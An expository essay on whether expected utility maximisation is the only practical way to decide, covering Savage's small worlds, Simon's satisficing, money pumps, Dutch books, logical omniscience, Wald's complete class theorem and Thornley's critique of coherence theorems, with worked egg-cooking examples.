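# Expected utility maximisation and the limits of computation: is it the only practical way to decide?

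## What the claim says and the ways it can be read

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, puts a number on how good each possible result would be and multiplies it by the probability of that result. It then adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as the orthodox normative theory, meaning the standard account of how one ought to choose. Statisticians, economists and many researchers who design artificial agents rely on it.

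The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in the 1985 edition of *Making Decisions* that "there is essentially only one way to reach a decision sensibly": assigning probabilities to the uncertainties and utilities to the consequences, then choosing the decision with the greatest expected utility. A blogger who quotes the line in *Sexapedalianism* finds it outrageous and contrary to all human experience. Lindley and the blogger may have different claims in mind. The claim that there is only one sound or practical method could be about which choices are good, which steps an agent should go through, how to describe behaviour from outside, or what kind of agent to build. Limits on time, memory and computing power affect these claims very differently.

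### One decision, with numbers

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do now, a state is a way the world might be that affects the result, and an outcome is what follows from an act in a state. Leonard Savage explained the scheme with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, must go into the omelet or go to waste. The cook's possible acts are to break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

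The agent's probabilities measure how strongly it believes in each state, and they add up to 1. Its utilities measure how much it wants each outcome, which is not the same as the outcome's value in money. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), co-written by the forum user crazy88, illustrates the difference with a choice between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.5 million on average, but for someone with no savings, the first million may matter far more than the next two. If the utilities of $0, $1 million and $3 million are 0, 1,000 and 1,500, the certain million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble has 750.

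The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*). Savage gave no numbers for his omelet example, so the utilities below are illustrative. The last column assumes a 10 per cent chance that the egg is rotten.

| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 100 (six-egg omelet) | 0 (no omelet, five eggs lost) | 90 |
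| Break into saucer | 95 (six-egg omelet, saucer to wash) | 80 (five-egg omelet, saucer to wash) | 93.5 |
| Throw away | 80 (five-egg omelet, good egg wasted) | 85 (five-egg omelet) | 80.5 |

Using the saucer has the highest expected utility, 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5. It stays the best act as long as the chance of rot is between 1 in 17 and 3 in 4. Below that range the cook should use the bowl, and above it the cook should throw the egg away unopened. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of the acts.

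### Four readings

As a *standard of evaluation*, expected utility maximisation determines which choice was best, whether or not anyone could have worked it out. At a 10 per cent risk the saucer was best, and a cook who used it out of habit chose as well as one who drew up the table. A lucky outcome does not make a choice any better by this standard. crazy88 retells a case from Martin Peterson's textbook in which Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own in 1700. He won because a blizzard blinded the Russians, so the decision turned out to be right even though it was irrational.

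Read as a *decision procedure*, the rule is to write out the acts and states, fix the numbers, multiply, add and compare. The cook with the lifelong habit did none of this. An exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference between the two readings. Suppose you can turn left, turn right, or compute which turn has the higher expected utility and then take it. If computing takes any time or effort, turning one way immediately generally has a higher expected utility than computing first, because the calculation would only bring you to the better turn later. An agent who meets the standard of maximising expected utility will therefore often skip the procedure.

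That argument relies on logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such an agent, unlike a real one, never needs to calculate. Schwarz gives the example of an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everybody accepts, but hardly anybody would find it in time.

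An *as-if representation* is a set of probabilities and utilities under which every recorded choice comes out best. The representation does not show whether the choices were good or how they were made. An observer could look for one by watching the cook for many mornings. A single choice is no test, since each of the three acts is best at some level of risk. But a pattern of choices can fail the test, because no set of numbers fits a cook who, facing the same egg, prefers the bowl to the saucer, the saucer to throwing the egg away, and throwing it away to the bowl. The axioms of expected utility are conditions on preferences that rule out such cycles, among other things. Holden Karnofsky points out in *The Bayesian Mindset* that the theorems built on these conditions are about acting like a maximiser and do not require anyone to write the numbers down.

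A *designer's standard* applies expected utility to the procedure for choosing rather than to each choice. Under it, one should build the agent, or adopt the habit, whose procedure has the highest expected utility over the cases it will meet. Suppose half the eggs are fresh, with a 2 per cent chance of rot, and half are old, with a 10 per cent chance. Given the utilities in the table, the bowl is better for fresh eggs (98 against 94.7 for the saucer) and the saucer is better for old ones. A cook who works this out afresh for every egg averages 95.75, minus the utility lost by calculating. A cook who always uses the saucer averages 94.1 and calculates nothing. If calculating loses more than 1.65 units per egg, the designer should prefer the cook who always uses the saucer. A cook who simply uses the bowl for fresh eggs and the saucer for old ones does better than either, averaging the full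 95.75 without arithmetic, though someone must first find that rule by doing the sums once or by trial and error.

A person can therefore accept some readings of the claim and reject others, even for this one breakfast. The saucer cook may meet the designer's standard, but follows no expected utility procedure and, by the standard of evaluation, chooses wrongly about every fresh egg. An observer could still represent the cook as a perfect maximiser who believes every egg carries a 10 per cent risk.

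Moral philosophers drew part of the same distinction when they argued about act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics objected that nobody could apply it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for choosing them. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, likewise recommends simple maxims for everyday choices and keeps the utilitarian criterion as a backdrop for large ones. This reply answers the objection, but a criterion defended this way is no longer, by itself, a practical method.

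### Who has claimed what

Savage wanted the theory mainly as a check. He would use it "to police my own decisions for consistency" and, where possible, to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. He compared it to logic, which helps people find contradictions among their beliefs although nobody believes everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics. He thought it ridiculous as a procedure for a whole life, because the agent would have to choose now one policy covering every contingency until death. Even planning a picnic or playing chess that way was "utterly beyond our power". He proposed working instead in "small worlds", problems cut down until one can consider every state, like the state of one egg. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting them and said the selection was a matter of judgment and experience. That is a large gap if one wants a complete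 procedure, because the theory does not cover the step that decides what goes into the table.

Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, takes Savage to have held that the theory is valid only in small worlds. Savage's text supports a slightly weaker claim. He wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and he called the task absurd because no human being could carry it out, though he also doubted that anyone could make the largest world, the entire history of the universe, precise enough to use. Binmore limits the theory as a standard for evaluating decisions, whereas Savage objected mostly to its use as a procedure for making them.

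Guides to decision theory tend to take a position between Savage's and Lindley's. crazy88 distinguishes normative theory, which describes what an ideal agent with infinite computing power would choose, from descriptive theory, which describes what people in fact choose, and prescriptive theory, which advises imperfect agents who want to get closer to the ideal. This advice need not involve calculation. For example, basic training in microeconomics makes people less likely to keep spending money on something just because they have already spent money on it.

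The best-known informal defence of expected utility as a standard of evaluation is *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. Every maze that can be solved has a shortest path, whether or not the walker can find it. A walker with a poor memory does better to keep the left hand on the wall, which works in any maze where walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully says that the shortest path turns right here, the walker should still go left, because breaking the rule once could mean circling a detached island of walls forever. Yudkowsky calls the existence of a shortest path a law and the left-hand rule a tool. He counts Bayesian updating and the theorems about coherent choice as laws, along with the Carnot limit on the efficiency of heat engines. A law holds for every tool, including tools that make no use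 of it, and comparing a tool with the ideal can suggest improvements, such as a phone app that maps the maze. The essay grew out of an exchange with the writer David Chapman, who suspected that they really disagreed about whether it is good to have a normative theory that nobody can achieve, even in principle.

The maze comparison is weaker at one point. Two surveyors can agree on the length of a corridor, but the expected utility of a choice depends on the agent's own probabilities and utilities. If the agent has no definite ones, there is no definite maximum for the choice to fall short of. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, answers that an analyst who does not know the utility function can compare results across several plausible ones. Hullman treats the ideal agent as an upper bound on performance and argues that anyone who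 grades decisions is assuming some objective, stated or not. This seems right for the person grading, but it is less help to the person deciding when the best act differs between the plausible utility functions.

The statistician Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, rejected the word "only" more directly. He saw an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision at hand to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. In his view the analogy is sometimes good, but another argument can be more convincing.

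### Simon's case for bounded rationality

Herbert Simon made the classic attack on the procedure in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He pointed out that the economists' rational man must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, give each a probability, and never meet an unforeseen consequence. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity. He offered no experiments of his own and appealed openly to common experience.

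Simon proposed replacing the full calculation with a much coarser one. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. The dividing line is the agent's aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search tends to end. Simon named this method satisficing in 1956. It can greatly reduce the search. In the middle of a chess game, looking eight moves ahead for each side means examining about 10²⁴ legal variations. When Simon searched two such positions for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100.

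Simon's other example is the sale of a house to buyers who arrive one at a time. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect by refusing and acting optimally from then on. Suppose offers of $12,000, $15,000 and $18,000 are equally likely on each of three days, and the seller must sell on the third. A seller who waits until the third day can expect $15,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything less. The expected price from the second day on is therefore $16,000, and on the first day the seller should refuse anything below that. Following this strategy from the start gives an expected price of about $16,670. A satisficing seller who takes the first offer of $15,000 or more, and whatever comes on the last day, expects about $16,330, which is 2 per cent less, and needs no probabilities to follow the rule. With an aspiration level of $12,000, however,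 the same seller would expect only $15,000, so the result depends heavily on how the level is set. Simon's seller starts with a high level and adjusts it after watching the offers.

None of this refutes the standard of evaluation, and Simon did not claim that it did. He treated how to behave rationally within one's limits as a separate question from how the behaviour looks when "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He granted that we usually need a broader criterion covering both procedures to call one more rational than the other, which comes close to the designer's standard. But he cautioned that the agent generally does not know what resources a search will require, and has no settled weights for comparing different kinds of payoff.

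### Doubts from people who tried

Ordinary users have complained about the procedure too. A contributor to the forum LessWrong asked, in *How does real world expected utility maximization work?*, how Yudkowsky could have computed that a visit to New York would maximise his expected utility. He would have had to work out his preferences, turn them into numbers, and then compute the expected utility of computing the expected utility, and so on without end, before he could begin to list every possible action and estimate risks such as a plane crash. The replies mostly conceded the point. One called the method a tool for clarifying thought, worth using on matters such as insurance, investment and charity, where intuition is a poor guide. The questioner was not satisfied and asked what stops a person from adjusting utilities that come from introspection until the favoured option wins, which the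 arithmetic does not prevent.

In *The Problem of Thinking Too Much*, the statistician Diaconis (2003) recalls agonising over a move from Stanford to Harvard. A friend suggested that, as a leading decision theorist, he might list the costs and benefits and roughly calculate his expected utility. "Come on, Sandy, this is serious," he replied. He later thought he should have made the list, if only to find out what he really wanted, much as people who toss a coin find out which side they are hoping for while it is in the air. On that account, the exercise is useful even if one ignores the total. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody compared the results of calculating with the results of not calculating.

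### The vocabulary of computational limits

How hard the sums are to compute depends on the problem, and computer scientists have exact terms for this difficulty. An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that a machine can follow. Its running time is the number of steps the machine carries out, as a function of the length *n* of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and a problem with such an algorithm is called tractable.

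The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Thirty yes-or-no decisions make 2³⁰ plans, or about 1.07 billion, which a machine that evaluates a million plans a second can check in about 18 minutes. With sixty decisions, the same machine needs some 36,500 years. By comparison, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps for *n* decisions goes from 900 steps to 3,600. Descriptions of the world grow in the same way. Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 independent propositions, which can be true or false in more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and each combination needs a probability and a utility. But a problem with many combinations is not necessarily hard. If the thirty decisions do not affect one another, the agent can settle each separately, making thirty comparisons instead of about a billion.

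To prove hardness, theorists sort problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different, but no one has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so an NP-hard problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP.

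Diaconis gives the example of dividing objects between two suitcases so that the suitcases' weights are as nearly equal as possible. Adding up the weights in a proposed packing is easy, but finding the best packing is NP-hard. His statement that no known method beats trying every packing is a little too strong, because a simple bookkeeping method is quick when the weights are small whole numbers. Ron Graham proposed a shortcut that goes through the objects from heaviest to lightest and puts each into whichever suitcase is currently lighter. With weights of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, this gives 7 and 5, although 6 and 6 is possible. Graham proved that the heavier suitcase never weighs more than 7/6 of what it would in the best packing. Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that is always exactly right, but it doesn't rule out easy cases or good approximations.

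Uncomputability is a stricter barrier. A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves every case of it, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example, from Alan Turing's 1936 work, is deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Chess is computable. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, and a long enough search would determine which. Two logically omniscient players would therefore know the outcome of perfect play before the first move. Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, by contrast, is uncomputable, so no machine, however fast, will ever run it exactly.

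## Axioms and coherence arguments for expected utility

Defenders of expected utility usually start from conditions on preferences that look harder to reject than the rule itself. They then prove that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s.

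### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. Write *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the four axioms roughly as follows:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
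- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: an agent who strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every Z and every *p* between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse.

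An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function under which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To prove this, we build the function from the agent's preferences. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. In the earlier choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble on $3 million, the utilities of $0, $1 million and $3 million were 0, 1,000 and 1,500. On the new scale, $1 million has a utility of 2/3, so the agent would trade it for any gamble with more than a two-in-three chance of $3 million and nothing otherwise. The independence axiom then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery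 with its equivalent gamble on the best and worst outcomes. The overall chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

The theorem therefore yields an as-if representation, in which the utilities summarise preferences the agent already has. It gives no guidance on which preference to form to someone who has not yet formed one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions the hope that real people might reliably meet the constraints on preferences without computing expected utilities. That may work when the choices are few and simple. But if a utility function is hard to maximise, any agent whose choices always maximise it has somehow solved that hard problem, even if it never computed an expected utility.

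### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for casino games. A cook wondering whether the sixth egg is rotten has no given probability to use. Savage's theorem covers this case because it derives both the agent's probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences.

Savage thought that asking people which of two events is more probable was a poor way to find out what they believe, and wanted a test based on behaviour. Suppose the cook can choose between winning £10 if the egg is rotten and winning £10 if four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads. Choosing the egg shows that the cook thinks rot more probable than 1 in 16. If the cook would rather bet on three heads in three tosses than on the egg, the cook thinks rot less probable than 1 in 8. Bets on longer series of tosses narrow the range further. If an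 agent's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, a single probability function fits all such choices, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility under it.

Most of the argument over the postulates is about the sure-thing principle. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act is better.

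Savage himself once broke this rule. Binmore reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that the French economist Maurice Allais gave him a set of choices in Paris, and that Savage answered inconsistently, then revised his answers when somebody pointed this out. One version of the puzzle uses a hundred numbered tickets. Option A pays $1 million on every ticket. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Options C and D are the same as A and B except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. Many people choose A over B and D over C. This breaks the rule because A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, while on tickets 1 to 11 C is identical to A and D to B.

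Another postulate requires that learning about the state of the world never reverses a preference between consequences. A person who prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket will change their mind on learning that tomorrow's picnic is nowhere near water. Savage replied that buying the suit is an act, and its consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends. This seems a fair answer, but it depends on being free to redescribe outcomes, which causes trouble later.

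### Sure losses

Savage defended the axioms by introspection. When he noticed that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt much the same discomfort as he did about contradictory beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He admitted that he could not really refute someone who felt no such discomfort. Coherence arguments are meant to provide a stronger defence by showing that agents who break the axioms accept avoidable losses.

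A money pump is a series of trades that an agent with cyclic preferences accepts one by one, although together they leave her with what she started with and less money. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each improvement. She starts with A and £100. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and £1, then B for C and £1, then A for B and £1. She accepts each offer and ends up with A and £97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, she has A and £1.

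This simple pump fails against a collector who knows the three offers in advance and looks ahead. She can see that if she accepts the second offer, she will then trade B for A. She prefers C to A, so she stops at C after paying £1 once. By her own preferences, she is better off than when she began. Philosophers have designed other sequences of offers that work against agents who look ahead, and Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives an argument of this type for each of the four axioms. His argument for continuity is weaker than the others. It shows that certain violators will pay a penny to avoid a chance of a bad outcome, however small that chance is, which may be foolish but is not a guaranteed loss.

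An agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.3 to rain tomorrow, 0.3 to snow, and 0.5 to one or the other, and is certain that it won't do both. A bookmaker sells her a bet that pays £10 if it rains and another that pays £10 if it snows, for £3 each. He also buys from her, for £5, a bet that pays £10 if it does either. She has paid £6 and received £5, and she owes him any £10 she wins, so she loses £1 whatever the weather.

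The argument is completed by a converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It states that if the forecaster's probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of bets at her odds guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* nevertheless lists several gaps between the theorem and the conclusion that incoherence is irrational. The forecaster can decline to bet, and Binmore doubts that any financier has ever felt obliged to take one side or the other of every bet on offer. The bookmaker may be absent or incompetent, and someone who took the other side of each bet would give her a guaranteed profit of £1. Alan Hájek called this a "Czech Book". He also showed how to repair the argument, by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. But a further argument is needed to show that the forecaster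 ought to change her beliefs because she could suffer a loss.

### When both sides have to compute

The forecaster's three numbers are easy to check, but a bounded agent with thousands of beliefs has a harder task. The rules of probability require it to assign a probability of 1 to every tautology, a statement that is true purely because of how words such as "and", "or" and "not" combine. Checking a statement built from thirty simple ones with a truth table takes about a billion rows. Faster methods exist, but no algorithm can test all such statements in polynomial time unless P = NP. Once the statements include "all" and "some", no algorithm can settle every case. An agent that tries to be coherent may therefore have no way to check whether it is.

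The exploiter faces a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an agent who has to bet may have reason to expect no loss, if making a book against her would require knowing a very complicated logical truth. But an exploiter needs to find only one incoherence, while an agent must remove them all to be fully coherent. An exploiter can also choose questions that are hard only for the other person. Somebody who multiplies 181 by 457 immediately knows factors of 82,717, and can offer bets on them to people who would have to search for them. A sensible defence that requires no probability theory is to be suspicious of strangers who offer bets about arithmetic.

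Removing incoherence also takes work, and the axioms do not determine which belief to change. The forecaster could raise her probability for rain or snow to 0.6, or lower the other two to 0.25 each. The choice matters if she cares about accuracy. We can measure her error by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. On a dry day her original error is 0.43, and raising the combined probability to 0.6 increases it to 0.54. Changing the three probabilities to about 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533 instead reduces the error by 0.003 whatever the weather. Under this measure, incoherent probabilities can always be improved in this way, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used results of this kind to argue for coherence. His argument is stronger than the betting one because it doesn't need a bookmaker. However, the guaranteed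 gain here is tiny, and the forecaster would probably improve her accuracy more by spending the time checking the sky.

Binmore makes the same point against Savage, whose axioms require consistency but not accuracy. Physicists know quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but keep both because each predicts well in its own domain. Abandoning one for the sake of consistency would make their predictions worse.

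### Logical omniscience

Savage admitted that a person who believed everything that followed from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. The rules of probability in effect require this, because they assign probability 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine. A person who has not done the calculation will reasonably give each digit a probability of 1/10. These probabilities add up to 1 and look consistent, but anyone who has looked up the digit can buy a bet on it from this person for 10p, collect £1, and make a certain profit of 90p.

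Someone who picked a digit at random and was fully confident in it would avoid that kind of intermediate probability, but would be wrong nine times in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which an agent who is forced to bet may do better by posting odds of 0 or 1 even though her evidence supports something in between, so following the coherence argument would mean adopting a belief she has no grounds for.

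In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed dropping the requirement of omniscience. The Dutch book argument counts a loss as certain if it occurs in every logically possible world. Hacking replaced these with the worlds that are possible for the person, roughly those the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. All ten digits are then possible, and the person who gives each 1/10 faces no certain loss, because in nine of the ten worlds the buyer's bet fails and the person keeps the 10p. The forecaster is still at fault, because she knows that rain and snow exclude each other and loses in every world she considers possible. Working out the digit eliminates nine of the worlds, so a calculation changes the person's probabilities in much the same way as an observation does.

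Hacking's test matches ordinary judgments about who is being unreasonable, but it weakens the theory, perhaps too much. The forecaster would pass if she had never noticed that her three beliefs were connected, and an agent who avoided reasoning altogether could escape nearly every requirement. The theory also needs an account of which logical facts an agent ought to have worked out, given how much effort that takes and what is at stake. Logical induction, a later proposal, instead requires that no trader limited to polynomial time can exploit the agent without bound.

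Ignorance of logic may be only part of the difficulty. Schwarz (2026) points out that people also fail to retrieve what they know because they have stored it in the wrong format or indexed it badly. Standard Bayesian theory treats all information as instantly accessible. Schwarz would like a model that drops this assumption without depending on the details of how a particular mind works, but is not sure that one exists.

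### Small worlds

A small world, in Savage's sense, is one in which logical omniscience is nearly feasible. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore calls a world small if the agent can always look before it leaps, and large if it contains bridges that the agent cannot cross in advance. Savage's son interprets the restriction to small worlds the same way in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Probability Management, 2020).

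Binmore's later paper explains what the looking involves. An agent, whom he calls Alice, starts with gut judgments. She works out what she would believe after each piece of evidence that might arrive, notices where these beliefs conflict, revises her judgments and checks again. She has a genuine prior only when her judgments no longer need revising. When evidence arrives, Bayesian updating then gives her an answer she has already examined. In a large world, however, she has to leave most contingencies unexamined. Suppose she thinks one event more likely than another, and then learns something she never seriously considered. Thinking it through for the first time, she may reasonably reverse that ranking, even where Bayes' rule, applied to her old probabilities, would have preserved it. Isaac Newton, for example, can't be blamed for not having worked out in advance what to believe if velocities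 near the speed of light turned out not to add up in the usual way.

Binmore compares applying Savage's theory beyond small worlds to using Euclid's geometry on a globe, where the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. He still considers Bayesian decision theory as good a modelling tool as any available, and asks its users to give up only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in all situations. A defender could point out that the theory still serves as a standard for evaluating decisions, because an ideal Alice would have examined every bridge. But the actual Alice has to revise her judgments before she can apply the theory, and nobody has a formal model of how she should do that.

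### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald compared decision rules, each of which tells the agent what to do for every observation it might make. In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli traces economists' picture of the rational agent as a Bayesian statistician back to this work.

Suppose the cook can sniff the egg before choosing. A rotten egg smells 80 per cent of the time, and a good one seems to smell 10 per cent of the time. A rule assigns an act to each observation, so three acts and two observations give nine rules. The table gives each rule's average utility for good and for rotten eggs, using the utilities from the original example.

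| If no smell | If smell | Egg good | Egg rotten | Best when the chance of rot is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Bowl | 100 | 0 | below 0.8% |
| Bowl | Saucer | 99.5 | 64 | 0.8% to 22% |
| Bowl | Throw away | 98 | 68 | never |
| Saucer | Bowl | 95.5 | 16 | never |
| Saucer | Saucer | 95 | 80 | 22% to 27% |
| Saucer | Throw away | 93.5 | 84 | 27% to 93% |
| Throw away | Bowl | 82 | 17 | never |
| Throw away | Saucer | 81.5 | 81 | never |
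| Throw away | Throw away | 80 | 85 | above 93% |

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. The rule "bowl, or saucer if it smells" dominates the perverse rule that reverses these acts. The rule "bowl, or throw away if it smells" is less obviously bad, because no single rule in the table beats it in both columns. But a cook could roll a die, follow "bowl, or saucer if it smells" on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and always use the saucer on a 5 or 6. This mixture dominates "bowl, or throw away if it smells", because it averages the same 98 for good eggs and 69.3 instead of 68 for rotten ones.

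Every undominated rule in the table is a Bayes rule, meaning it maximises expected utility for some prior. If each rule is plotted as a point, with its result for good eggs on the horizontal axis and its result for rotten eggs on the vertical axis, the mixtures fill in a polygon and the undominated rules lie on its upper right edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line with the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives the odds between the two states, and hence a prior under which no other rule does better. Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. Under certain conditions, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. Limits matter when there are infinitely many states. For example, if one estimates an unknown quantity from a single reading with normally distributed error, and squared error is the loss, no rule dominates reporting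 the reading itself. No proper prior makes that rule optimal, but it is the limit of the Bayes rules for increasingly wide normal priors.

This is probably the most impressive of the theorems for somebody who distrusts priors, because it doesn't assume any. Savage similarly noted that domination appealed to statisticians of Wald's school because people who agree on the value of consequences must agree on certain choices even if their probabilities differ. But the theorem assumes a utility for each act in each state, so it cannot show that an agent ought to have utilities. It also doesn't determine how to choose between undominated rules, such as "always the bowl" and "always throw it away".

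For a bounded agent, the larger limitation is that the comparison includes every rule, however hard it is to find or run. With twenty yes-or-no signs instead of one smell, there are about a million possible observations, and the number of rules has roughly 500,000 digits. With infinitely many possible observations, the comparison even includes uncomputable rules. The best rule an agent can run may therefore be a dominated one. For example, a kitchen robot's memory might hold routines only for using the bowl and for throwing the egg away. At a 10 per cent risk of rot, its best rule is "bowl, or throw away if it smells", with an expected utility of 95, although a mixture that it cannot run dominates this rule. A designer could apply Wald's reasoning to just the programs that the robot can run, taking into account the resources each one uses. An undominated program, or mixture of programs, would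 then be the best one under some prior over the situations the robot might meet. This supports the designer's use of expected utility to choose a program, but it doesn't settle whether the chosen program calculates any expected utilities itself.

### Do coherence theorems exist?

Some writers on AI safety, following a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and later essays by Yudkowsky, have drawn a stronger conclusion from these arguments. They hold that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. They think sufficiently advanced machines will avoid such strategies and will therefore be representable as expected utility maximisers.

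Thornley answers that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems derive a representation from axioms and do not involve losses. Dutch books concern losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps do connect preferences with losses, but they are arguments with substantive premises, and Thornley thinks these premises fail in the argument for completeness. This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness.

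Thornley's argument depends on the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose either one if it gains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she does not prefer what she has, and then swaps the album for the egg alone for the same reason. She has now lost a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to make both trades. She can adopt the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album rather than trade it for the egg alone.

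Thornley proves that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one. But the policy requires a bounded agent to remember what she turned down and look ahead through the possible trades, and a forgetful agent with gaps in her preferences can still lose the dollar. Thornley blames such a loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning, not on her preferences. This is a reasonable defence of the preferences, but somebody building a forgetful machine would still want to avoid the loss.

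A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the title was plainly wrong, and that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible routes to a Dutch book. Other readers argued that "coherence theorem" had only ever meant a result connecting the avoidance of some kind of self-defeating behaviour with some kind of consistency. Dutch book theorems and Wald's theorem clearly qualify by that definition. The dispute is partly about what the term means, but Thornley is right that none of the theorems shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid sure losses.

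In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Savage had earlier considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable. He guessed that this would be a "blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Economists have since explored the idea by describing an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Such an agent still uses expected utilities, but often has no single best act.

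In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) side with Thornley and cite a choice rule by Sami Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They add that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. They also ask whether an intelligent agent would comply with the axioms even if the coherence arguments succeed. Full compliance can be intractable, and Modibo Camara has shown that agents who insist on choices that are both tractable and coherent may have to give up even approximately maximising their original utility function.

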